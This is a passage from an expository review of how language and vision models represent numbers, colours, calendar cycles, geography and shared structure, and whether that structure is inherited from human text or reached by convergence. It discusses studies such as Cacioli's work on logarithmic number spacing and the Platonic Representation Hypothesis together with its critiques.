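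The distribution of numbers in text is close to the required one but does not match it. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in half a million web documents and found that frequency fell roughly as 1/*s*^0.77. Integrating this gives a scale proportional to *s*^0.23. The table shows the resulting distances, with the step from 1 to 10 set to 1.

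| Frequency | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers equally common | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1/*s*^0.77 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 1/*s* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The measured distribution thus predicts strong compression, though weaker than logarithmic. The smallest noticeable difference should grow as *s*^0.77, or 5.9-fold for each tenfold increase in *s*. A system that needed a 20 per cent difference at 10 would need about 12 per cent at 100 and 7 per cent at 1,000, whereas under Weber's law it would need 20 per cent at all three.

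### Logarithmic spacing in three models

Cacioli mainly tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and later added Qwen-2.5-7B. Cacioli gave each model 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, with each number in five short sentences, and averaged the model's activity for each number over those sentences. Cacioli then measured the distance between every pair of averages and used RSA to compare those distances with even spacing and with logarithmic spacing.

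Logarithmic spacing fit best at every layer that Cacioli had chosen in advance, in all three models. In Llama's best layers, the RSA score was between 0.93 and 0.96 for logarithmic spacing and between 0.51 and 0.69 for even spacing. Qwen's scores were lower, mostly 0.79 or below. Rank-based RSA cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth forms of compression, so Cacioli also fitted curves to the distances. The fitted scale was *s*^0.01 in each model, which is almost a pure logarithm.

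Earlier studies had disagreed about this. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found compression with PCA but not with a method that finds directions related to the number's value. Cacioli thinks both results are right, because a smooth curve is straight enough over short stretches for a linear probe to recover values from it. A probe can also fit perfectly because it has many more activations than numbers to fit. Cacioli's own probe had 4,096 activations and only 26 numbers, so its perfect fit at every layer is not evidence of how the model represents numbers.

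An embedding can contain both the wave patterns and this compression. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied the numbers 1 to 9 in several models and tasks. Similarity between embeddings depended on the distance and ratio between the numbers, much as human comparison times do. In one model trained on extra mathematics, the direction separating odd from even numbers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for size, at 88.8 degrees, so either could change with almost no effect on the other. Cacioli likewise found that the number of digits affected the distances between embeddings, but it explained only 8 to 15 per cent of their variance, compared with 55 to 63 per cent for the logarithm of the number.

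### Numbers a model holds but does not use

Human-like spacing did not reliably produce human-like choices. Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger when they were written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's Weber fraction was 0.20, within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli treats as human. Mistral's was 0.53, and its accuracy followed the absolute difference between the quantities more closely than their ratio. Qwen, which was not part of the original plan, had a Weber fraction of 0.18.

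These fractions are weak evidence that the models resemble people. The 95 per cent interval for Llama runs from 4 to 36 per cent, and Qwen's is wider still. Human values also vary widely. *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks* (Guillaume and Van Rinsveld, 2018), a meta-analysis of more than 68 experiments, reports values for young adults from below 10 to above 60 per cent, a range that includes even Mistral's. Llama's pattern of errors also looks unlike a person's. It was right 75 per cent of the time when the quantities differed by 5 per cent, and only 89 per cent of the time when one was three times the other. Someone with a threshold of 20 per cent would do little better than guess in the first case and would hardly ever be wrong in the second. Llama may have made mistakes in converting phrases such as "three dozen" into 36, which have little to do with how it spaces numbers.

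The gap between representation and performance seems wider for durations and distances. Both main models spaced times from a second to a year and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres logarithmically, yet they compared them with only 47 to 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. But the questions mixed units, and the models represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" quite differently, so they may have failed at conversion. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test in single units if this happened, but the repeat was not done.

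Mistral also got only 50 per cent on plain comparisons such as 47 against 83, because it kept choosing the option in the same position. Cacioli concludes that it has the representation but cannot use it. This conclusion seems too strong, since both main models scored above 97 per cent on another set of digit comparisons in the same study. The format of the question is a more likely cause of Mistral's low score.

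Cacioli tested which layers matter by shifting the models' activity along the direction a probe had learned for size, then comparing the effect on the answers with that of shifts in random directions. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern is weaker, the shift along the size direction had 4.1 times the effect of a random one. At layer 23, where the pattern is clearest, it had 1.2 times the effect. The layer that is most human-like by RSA may therefore contribute little to how the model compares numbers. However, the effect at layer 5 was only 2.8 percentage points, and the two ratios were closer in Mistral, at 2.9 and 2.3. A model's later layers could also use size in a way that a shift along one direction does not affect.

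*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) provides cleaner evidence of the gap between what models encode about numbers and what they answer. Seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were asked questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A linear probe on the models' internal activity identified the larger number 93 to 99 per cent of the time, but the models' answers were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no errors.

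The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on many such questions, while the models saw only one example. Two models nearly always gave the second number, apparently copying that example. Training on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57 to 92 per cent, and to 95 per cent when the training also rewarded a representation that a probe could read. The models already had the information but needed some training to use it in their answers. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 reached 94 per cent with one example, so the gap between what models represent and what they answer may be mostly a weakness of small models, though nobody outside OpenAI could probe GPT-4.1's internal activity to check.

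### Whether text statistics are enough

Cacioli suggests that the statistics of the training text may be enough to produce logarithmic spacing, without a brain's limits on energy, firing rates and number of neurons. If so, brains and models would share one important constraint, the distribution of numbers, and would have reached the same spacing under very different resource limits.

Efficient coding offers less direct support than it seems to for the conclusion that text statistics alone produce a logarithmic number scale in language models. Ganguli and Simoncelli derive the logarithm from a trade-off: using more neurons for small numbers leaves fewer for large ones. That trade-off exists only if resources are limited. Cacioli mentions one possible limit in language models, which is that numbers must share a few thousand dimensions with everything else a model represents. But the explanation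 would then depend on that limit as well as on text statistics, and someone would have to show that those dimensions are scarce.

The amount of compression does not fit well either. Based on how often numbers appear in text, the theory predicts that the step from 100 to 1,000 should be nearly three times as long as the step from 1 to 10, but the two are almost equal on the scale Cacioli measured. Cacioli considers the exponent of 0.77 close enough to 1, but the models compress numbers more than the basic theory predicts. Other versions of the theory could be made to fit. *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (2012) derives a different power law for each of a family of goals, and *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) derives logarithmic scales from the principle that a system should convey about the same amount of information in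 environments with different statistics. Because the theory is this flexible, logarithmic spacing is weak evidence for any one version of it.

None of these studies changed the frequencies, which would be a direct test. One could adapt Fu and colleagues' method by removing small numbers from the training text until all sizes were equally common, training a new model, and checking whether its spacing became more even. As Cacioli acknowledges, the existing evidence shows only that this frequency distribution and this spacing occur together.

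Even a successful test of that kind would not rule out inheritance, because the distribution may be a product of the human number sense. Dehaene and Mehler considered this as one of four explanations for why small numbers are so common in language. If people have a vivid sense of the difference between 3 and 4 but a vague one of the difference between 1,003 and 1,004, they will mention 3 and 4 more often and round the others to 1,000. *The compositional nature of number concepts* relies on the same link when it uses the frequencies of number words as evidence of how people represent numbers. A model trained on such text could acquire human compression from people's habits of counting and rounding, without facing the problem that produced it in humans.

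Image networks trained without text are more informative on this point, because human writing can't explain how they represent numbers. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) reports that such networks, when shown pictures of one to nine objects, also represent number with distance, size and ratio effects. However, more objects usually cover more of a picture, so the networks may partly be responding to area, and the range from 1 to 9 is narrow. The results on logarithmic spacing up to 1,000 come from three transformer language models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained largely on human text.

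## Colour, calendars and maps in models that read only text

A model trained only on text encounters colours and cities only as names, whereas numbers appear in text directly. If the model arranges colours and places roughly as people do, it must have learned the arrangement from what people wrote, so inheritance is the natural explanation. Convergence is still possible where the writing follows some regularity in the world, such as the seasons, that any learner would have to learn in order to predict the text.

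### Colour and the other senses

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested the early language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They took the 18 most common colour terms from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They gave each term a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. They then used RSA to test whether terms close together in CIELAB also had similar embeddings.

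In sentences taken from the web, BERT's best layer scored 0.26 and ELECTRA's 0.25. FastText's fixed word vectors scored 0.23, and a table of the words found near each colour term scored up to 0.17. RoBERTa reached 0.33 at one layer when given colour terms on their own, but scores in that setting averaged close to zero across layers. Abdou and colleagues consider the pretrained models markedly better than the simple methods. With 18 terms, BERT's lead of 0.03 over FastText is weak support for this view, and much of the signal evidently comes from which words occur near one another. The fit was better for warm colours than for cool ones, which Abdou and colleagues connect to evidence that people communicate warm colours more efficiently.

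In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two stimuli were. They described each stimulus in writing and included three human ratings in the prompt as examples. For colours they used hex codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue on a screen. The table gives the best model's correlation with human judgements.

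| Quality | Stimuli | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 |

The human ratings for pitch and consonants were new, so the models can't have memorised them. Of the three models, only GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, yet its lead over the other two was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch or taste (0.16 each).

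The three high scores are for qualities that a number can specify. A model could judge two hex codes similar because their digits are similar, without representing how the colours look. High correlations can also hide errors about individual colours. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems with 93 colours and a method that ignores the labels.

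Suppose people place red and orange 1 apart, orange and blue 5 apart, and red and blue 6 apart. A model's table for three unnamed colours puts A and C 2 apart, A and B 10 apart, and B and C 12 apart. The two sets of distances match, except in scale, only if A is orange, B is blue and C is red. Kawakita and colleagues compared each table of 93 colours with the ratings of 426 people with typical colour vision. They had a program search for the best pairing in this way, then checked how many colours it had paired correctly.

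| Source of the colour distances | RSA score | Colours paired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Guessing would pair about 1 per cent of colours correctly. The method is strict because it counts a colour paired with its near neighbour as an error, and most of GPT-3.5's pairings were of that kind. Still, the method makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply applied a standard distance formula to the hex codes. Matching ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness to those of people with typical vision paired only 7.5 per cent of colours correctly. GPT-4's ratings were therefore far closer to those of people with typical vision than the colour-blind group's were, presumably because most writing about colour comes from people with typical vision.

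The shape of the arrangement also points to inheritance. The colours in Marjieh and colleagues' set range from 434 to 674 nanometres, but people find the violet end similar to the red end, so their similarity judgements form a wheel. GPT-4's ratings also formed a wheel, a shape that depends on human colour vision and doesn't follow from wavelength alone. GPT-4's colour categories also varied with the language of the prompt. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and when asked in Russian, GPT-4 divided the same hex codes between them, though its boundary was somewhat different from Russian speakers'.

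### Colour inside newer models

A model can produce human-like ratings even if its internal representations are unlike a human's. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, examined the internal activity of several models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the models were given hex codes, their representations of colours formed a wheel in the early-to-middle layers that mostly faded in later layers. The arrangements of pitches and tastes also faded, while the arrangement of emotions lasted through more layers.

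Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found a much weaker match. They gave six models written colour descriptions, from the plain "dark green" to the fanciful "garden's darkest night". Agreement with CIELAB ranged from 0 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, and also peaked before the final layers. Agreement between languages was higher, from 0.15 to 0.7. A model reading "garden's darkest night" has to represent gardens and darkness as well as a colour, so the different inputs may explain much of the disagreement with Singh and Chopra. Probes still classified colours with up to 96.7 per cent accuracy at the layers that matched CIELAB best, so colour information can be easy to extract even where it contributes little to overall similarity.

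Models that take images as well as text are still influenced by words. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that hues form a closed loop in these models, but that the hues people call green bunch together.

Results on pain call for similar caution, because vocabulary alone accounts for most of language models' success at distinguishing sentences about pain. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) represented each sentence as the average of its words' fixed vectors, ignoring word order. A score computed from these averages ranked a sentence about pain above a matched control sentence 85 to 88 per cent of the time. Language models did better on the same set, at 91 to 100 per cent.

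Inheritance is therefore the better explanation for colour. A stronger case for convergence would need a learner that had received nothing from human eyes or human writing. One could train a vision network without labels on images that record dozens of wavelength bands, since ordinary photographs record only three channels, chosen to suit human vision. If the network also arranged colours in a wheel, something in natural scenes would favour that arrangement. If it arranged them in a line or some other form, language models would almost certainly have copied the wheel from humans.

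### What people blind from birth know about colour

People blind from birth also learn about colour largely through language. *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024) cites five studies in which they understood many visual concepts similarly to sighted people. *Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling* (2024) describes substantial evidence that blind people use vision-related words in ways that show knowledge of the visual world. Some researchers attribute this to blind and sighted people hearing similar language.

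Knowledge gained from descriptions has gaps. According to *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), blind people can learn something about shape, texture and size from descriptions and inference, but a 2019 study found that they had much more difficulty than sighted people grouping and sorting animals by colour. Descriptions may leave out such colours because sighted people rarely need to tell each other that a crow is black.

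People can inherit knowledge in this way too, since a blind person who knows that orange lies between red and yellow has probably learned it from people who can see. The comparison with models is loose, however, because blind people also have touch, hearing and conversation, while models have far more text. A fairer test would be to train models on about as many words as a person hears while growing up, and check whether they have the same difficulty with animal colours. If they did, and models trained on more text did not, the gap would reflect how rarely people mention such facts.

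### Circles for days and months

Calendars are a better place to look for convergence because the seasons exist whether or not anyone writes about them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for representations that need more than one dimension. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a model's activity from a few features at a time, much as Olshausen and Field's program rebuilt patches of photographs. They grouped features that pointed in similar directions and found circles on which the days of the week and the months lay in calendar order.

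They also tested whether models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Four months from January is", Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions correctly. In Llama and Mistral, the researchers moved the activity for one day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activity at that point in the model with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activity there with the activity for the other day.

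### From word counts to a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada and colleagues derive such circles from how often words occur together. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be how often each occurs. The theory uses the quantity

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

*M* is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often. Simple embedding methods such as word2vec learn the strongest components of the table of *M* values. Each component gives every word a score, and a strong component gives similar scores to pairs of words with a high *M*.

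Now take the twelve months and suppose that *M* depends only on how far apart two months are, counting round the year. December and January then have the same value as June and July. Write *C*(*d*) for the value at a distance of *d* months, and suppose it falls as *d* grows. Once we subtract the average embedding, the scores in each component must add up to zero, so they can't all be equal. The smoothest way for scores to rise and fall around a ring is a single wave per year. No month is special, so the wave can peak anywhere, but two versions a quarter of a year apart are enough to make all the others:

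*x*(*m*) = cos(2π*m*/12), *y*(*m*) = sin(2π*m*/12).

If January is *m* = 0, it lies at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.5), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Every month satisfies *x*² + *y*² = 1, so the twelve points lie on a circle, spaced 30 degrees apart.

The remaining components are waves that repeat *k* times a year. The strength of each is

*λ*ₖ = Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12),

where the sum runs over all twelve months. Suppose *C* is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance.

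| Waves per year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The wave that repeats once a year is about twice as strong as the next, so a plot of the two leading components shows the months in a circle. The weaker waves bend the circle in further dimensions. Symmetry guarantees waves of some kind, but the once-a-year wave is strongest only because nearby months occur together most often. If writers usually paired each month with the one half a year away, a wave that repeats twice a year could be strongest instead, and the plot would then show January and July at the same point.

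Real text comes close to the assumption. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted months in 17 million words and word pieces from Wikipedia. The average for each distance between months explained 87 per cent of the variance among individual pairs, and the median step round the circle was 31 degrees. They also extended the theory to other symmetries, including the rotations of a sphere. Four astronomy books were enough to place stars and other objects very roughly on the celestial sphere.

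Karkada and colleagues then deleted every count of two months occurring together. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still formed the circle in the right order, because the months' co-occurrence with other words also reflects the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but number words did not help.

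This account explains how a model gets the circle from word counts, but not where the counts come from. The seven-day week is a human convention, so models inherit the weekday circle from people, as they do the base-10 patterns in number embeddings. The names and number of the months are conventions too, but the deletion test suggests that the month circle depends on the seasons and not just on people's habit of mentioning neighbouring months together. Any learner that had to predict snow, harvests and holidays would need to represent the time of year. I think the month circle is partly convergent, although none of these studies checked whether people represent months in the same way.

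Weather records would allow a cleaner test, because the network would have no human description of the seasons to copy. Researchers could replace the names of the months with arbitrary symbols and train a network on temperatures alone. A network that only had to predict the current temperature might give April and October similar embeddings, because in many places they are about equally warm. If it also had to predict whether the coming weeks would be warmer, it would have to distinguish the two months. A circle that appeared only under the second task would be good evidence of convergence.

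### How far the circle affects answers

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude in *Spokes, not a Ring* that Llama-3.1-8B represents the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" moved a weekday's representation towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next, as if the model placed hours between the days. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the effect, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the model's activity along the circle hardly changed the hour it predicted. When they moved the activity steadily round the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between.

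Llama-3.1-8B seems to count months by ordinary addition rather than by moving round the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same periodic representations of numbers, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, that it uses for ordinary sums, and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the relevant activity from a month question into an addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases.

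This is consistent with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, who changed which month the model had read. The circle seems to identify the starting month, while the calculation happens at the end of the prompt. But someone who had seen only the circle would probably have predicted the wrong method, and perhaps the wrong mistakes. The model's errors mostly occur when the answer passes the end of the year, which is not a special point on a circle.

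### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. Linear probes predicted each place's latitude and longitude, and each figure's year of death, from the models' activity at the end of the name. The probes on the largest model explained 91 per cent of the variance in location and 84 per cent in year of death for names held out from training. For places within New York City, they explained only 36 per cent of the variance in location.

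Gurnee and Tegmark raise the main difficulty, which is that the probe may have learned the map while the model represents only which country each place is in. If a model represents only that Lyon is in France, a probe trained on other French towns can learn to output the coordinates of central France, which are roughly right for Lyon. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries from the probe's training data, the largest model's average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to place a held-out country in the right direction but at the wrong position.

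Barenholtz reran the analysis with fixed word vectors. One set averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in a place's name. Another used a single vector for each Wikipedia article, so two places with the same name had separate vectors.

| Representation | Variance explained (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km |
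| Llama-2-7B | 89% / 90% | 758 km |

Answering with the average position of the correct country would explain about 96 per cent. Barenholtz therefore attributes most of Llama's advantage to identifying the right country, and for historical figures the right century. When whole continents were missing from the training data, predictions from every representation were worse than a constant guess. The GloVe result comes from mundane word associations, with names of eastern places closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and names of western places closer to words such as "ucla".

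Llama's median error was still less than a third as large as that of the fixed vectors, which is a real difference, and it ordered places within countries better than they did, though not well. Some evidence suggests that how a model represents dates affects its behaviour. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to do better on questions about time when a linear probe can read dates from them more accurately, and that the probe's accuracy on years predicts this better than its accuracy on months or days. This correlation may arise only because more capable models are better at both.

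Karkada and colleagues' account also covers maps. If American states are mentioned together more often the closer they are, the leading components of the co-occurrence statistics vary slowly across the country, and a probe can combine them into coordinates. Neighbouring places share languages, institutions and news, so people write about them together. I think the model inherits most of the map from the way writers already group places.

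Researchers can separate the two explanations only if the writers' map differs from the real one. They could simulate a country and generate accurate reports of journeys through it, including how long each took, written by narrators who are all mistaken about where one town is. A model trained on these reports would put the town where the narrators think it is if it had copied their map, and where it really is if it had worked out the layout from the journey times.

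## Whether different AI models converge on one representation

A vision network can learn from photographs without captions, and a language model can learn from text without pictures. If two such networks represent the same things in similar ways, neither can have copied the other, although people produced both the photographs and the text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different data, training objectives and kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things, as networks see only photographs or sentences. Under the hypothesis, better networks recover more of the underlying reality.

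### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards a shared representation. The first is the contravariance principle applied to many tasks at once. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that does many. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, small networks may fall short of it in different ways, while large ones can get close. But a large network can also fit the same data in many more ways than a small one, which ought to make large networks differ more. Huh and colleagues answer this with the third pressure, a bias in training towards simple solutions. They argue that this bias, which appears even when engineers do nothing to encourage it, grows with network size.

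"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more visual tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker ones varied. This is what we would expect if having to solve more tasks pushes networks toward the same representation, although stronger networks also tend to be larger and to have seen more data.

For an idealised world, Huh and colleagues derive the shared representation mathematically. The networks there learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, the representation *f* satisfies

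*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant.

The left side is the dot product of two embeddings, which is larger the more alike they are. *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often *a* and *b* occur together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are how often each occurs. If every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and different events never produce the same image or sentence, then any two images occur together as often as the two sentences for the same events. The vision network and the language model therefore learn the same similarities.

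If a dog is present 10 per cent of the time and a lead 5 per cent, they would appear together 0.5 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually appear together 2 per cent of the time, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. The ratio in text would still be 4 if writers mentioned half of all leads, whether or not a dog was present. But people tend to leave out what a reader would expect. If they mention only a quarter of the leads that appear with dogs but every lead that appears without one, the ratio in text falls to 1.43 and its logarithm to 0.36. The two networks would then learn different similarities from the same scenes, regardless of the networks' size.

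Huh and colleagues accept that the proof needs this one-to-one match and that real images and sentences don't have it. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) further object that language models mostly don't learn by telling real pairs from random ones, and that embeddings have at most a few thousand dimensions, too few to reproduce an arbitrary table of co-occurrences among billions of items.

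As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues used photographs to learn an arrangement of colours based on which colours appear together. It roughly matched both human colour perception and the arrangement in language models. Because this arrangement was learned from photographs, it can't have come from human writing, but it may still reflect the camera's bias towards human colour vision.

### Counting shared neighbours

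A vision network can't read a caption, so researchers give it a photograph, give the language model the caption, and treat the pair as one item. Huh and colleagues then used a *mutual nearest-neighbour* score. For each item, they listed the *k* closest items in each model and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. The score is the average share over all items.

In this invented example with five items and *k* = 2, each model places the items along a line so that the distances are easy to check.

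| Item | Position in vision network | Two nearest | Position in language model | Two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | dog, horse | 0 | dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | cat, horse | 1 | cat, horse | 2 |
| Horse | 3 | dog, cat | 7 | car, bus | 0 |
| Car | 8 | bus, horse | 9 | bus, horse | 2 |
| Bus | 10 | car, horse | 10 | car, horse | 2 |

The two models' neighbour lists share 8 of 10 entries, so the score is 0.8. The vision network puts the horse with the other animals, while the language model puts it with other things that carry people. The horse is 2 away from the dog in one model and 6 away in the other, but this difference doesn't affect the score, because the dog's neighbours are the same in both and the score compares only the lists.

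For *n* items, chance alone gives an average score of *k*/(*n* − 1). That is 0.5 here, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and *k* = 10, for which chance gives about 0.01.

Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision networks, and better vision networks also matched language models more closely. Language models that shared more neighbours with a vision network also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. However, the overlap score reached only about 0.16, so a picture and its caption had, on average, fewer than two of their ten neighbours in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that some of the gap comes from what short captions leave out.

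### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher without being more alike. One reason is that they are wider, meaning that they have more units to represent each item. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of items, as RSA does. Even two sets of random numbers have a CKA above zero, and this chance score rises with the ratio of units to items, which ranged from about 0.2 to 8 in their comparisons. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on width.

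Depth has a similar effect. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each allow 1,600, so the deeper pair has many more chances to score high by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues matched the photographs with captions at random, repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers, and did this many times. They took as a threshold, *τ*, roughly the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceeded. The calibrated score is

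(raw score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*),

or zero if the raw score is below *τ*. Suppose a small language model has a raw CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has a raw CKA of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.30. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.21, so the apparent improvement disappears.

Gröger and colleagues found a similar effect in 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between a pair's CKA similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for another measure that uses all the distances, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. They describe the trend in the measures that use all the distances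 as largely gone, though a correlation of 0.45 means some of it remains.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may itself remove a real trend. The threshold depends on the highest similarity that arises by chance between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. A layer with a high chance level can therefore raise the threshold for the whole network, even if the best real match lies in a different layer. In the first generation of Meta's LLaMA models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the networks, calibrated CKA kept its original trend with language-model size. Whether models converge globally is therefore still an open question, and the answer depends partly on whether it is fairer to compare the best-matching layers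 or fixed ones.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Whether the neighbour trend holds depends on how many items the models have to sort. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have just one other car to match, and any reasonable model will pick that car as its neighbour. In a much larger set, the models can pick different but sensible neighbours, because the vision network can find a car in the same pose and the language model can find a caption about the same make of car.

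Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raised the number of pictures from 1,024 to 15 million. The image–text score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single neighbour. Both scores are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so crowding alone can't explain the fall. When the number of neighbours was always 1 per cent of the set, the image–text score stayed steady.

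Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger set. Koepke and colleagues largely agree, since they also treat the larger sets as a test of finer detail. So a picture and its caption have much the same broad surroundings in the two models, but not the same nearest neighbours. That similarity is not enough to count as convergence if convergence means one shared representation.

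Newer language models don't continue the original trend well either. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models, old and new, with DINOv2, a vision network that learned without labels. They fitted a line to the older models' results and checked how well it predicted the results of models that beat the original study's strongest model on at least one benchmark. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the new models' average, because the match with DINOv2 had levelled off. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. Because each comparison used a fixed vision network, that network might have limited the match, but the levelling-off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

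Koepke and colleagues tested whether captions contain too little information by generating captions of up to 500 words for the standard ImageNet photographs. Longer captions improved the match between vision and language models at first, but the improvement stopped between 100 and 250 words. At best, the RSA score between a vision network and a language model was 51 to 58 per cent of the score between two vision networks. CKA, which depends more on the strongest dimensions, reached 83 to 92 per cent. Keeping only the three strongest components of each representation gave an RSA score of 0.75, and adding the others lowered it to 0.55. This result resembles Chen and Bonner's finding that vision networks and the visual cortex share a small core of dimensions.

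Koepke and colleagues say the models share categories but arrange the details within them differently. One of their own results doesn't fit this explanation well. When they compared only images of the same category, the vision–language score was 77 to 85 per cent of the vision–vision score, well above the figure for all images together. If the models differed mainly in the details within categories, that percentage should have been lower. Even a 500-word caption leaves out much of what a photograph records, so missing information could still account for some of the gap between the two scores.

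### Neighbours, links and attributes

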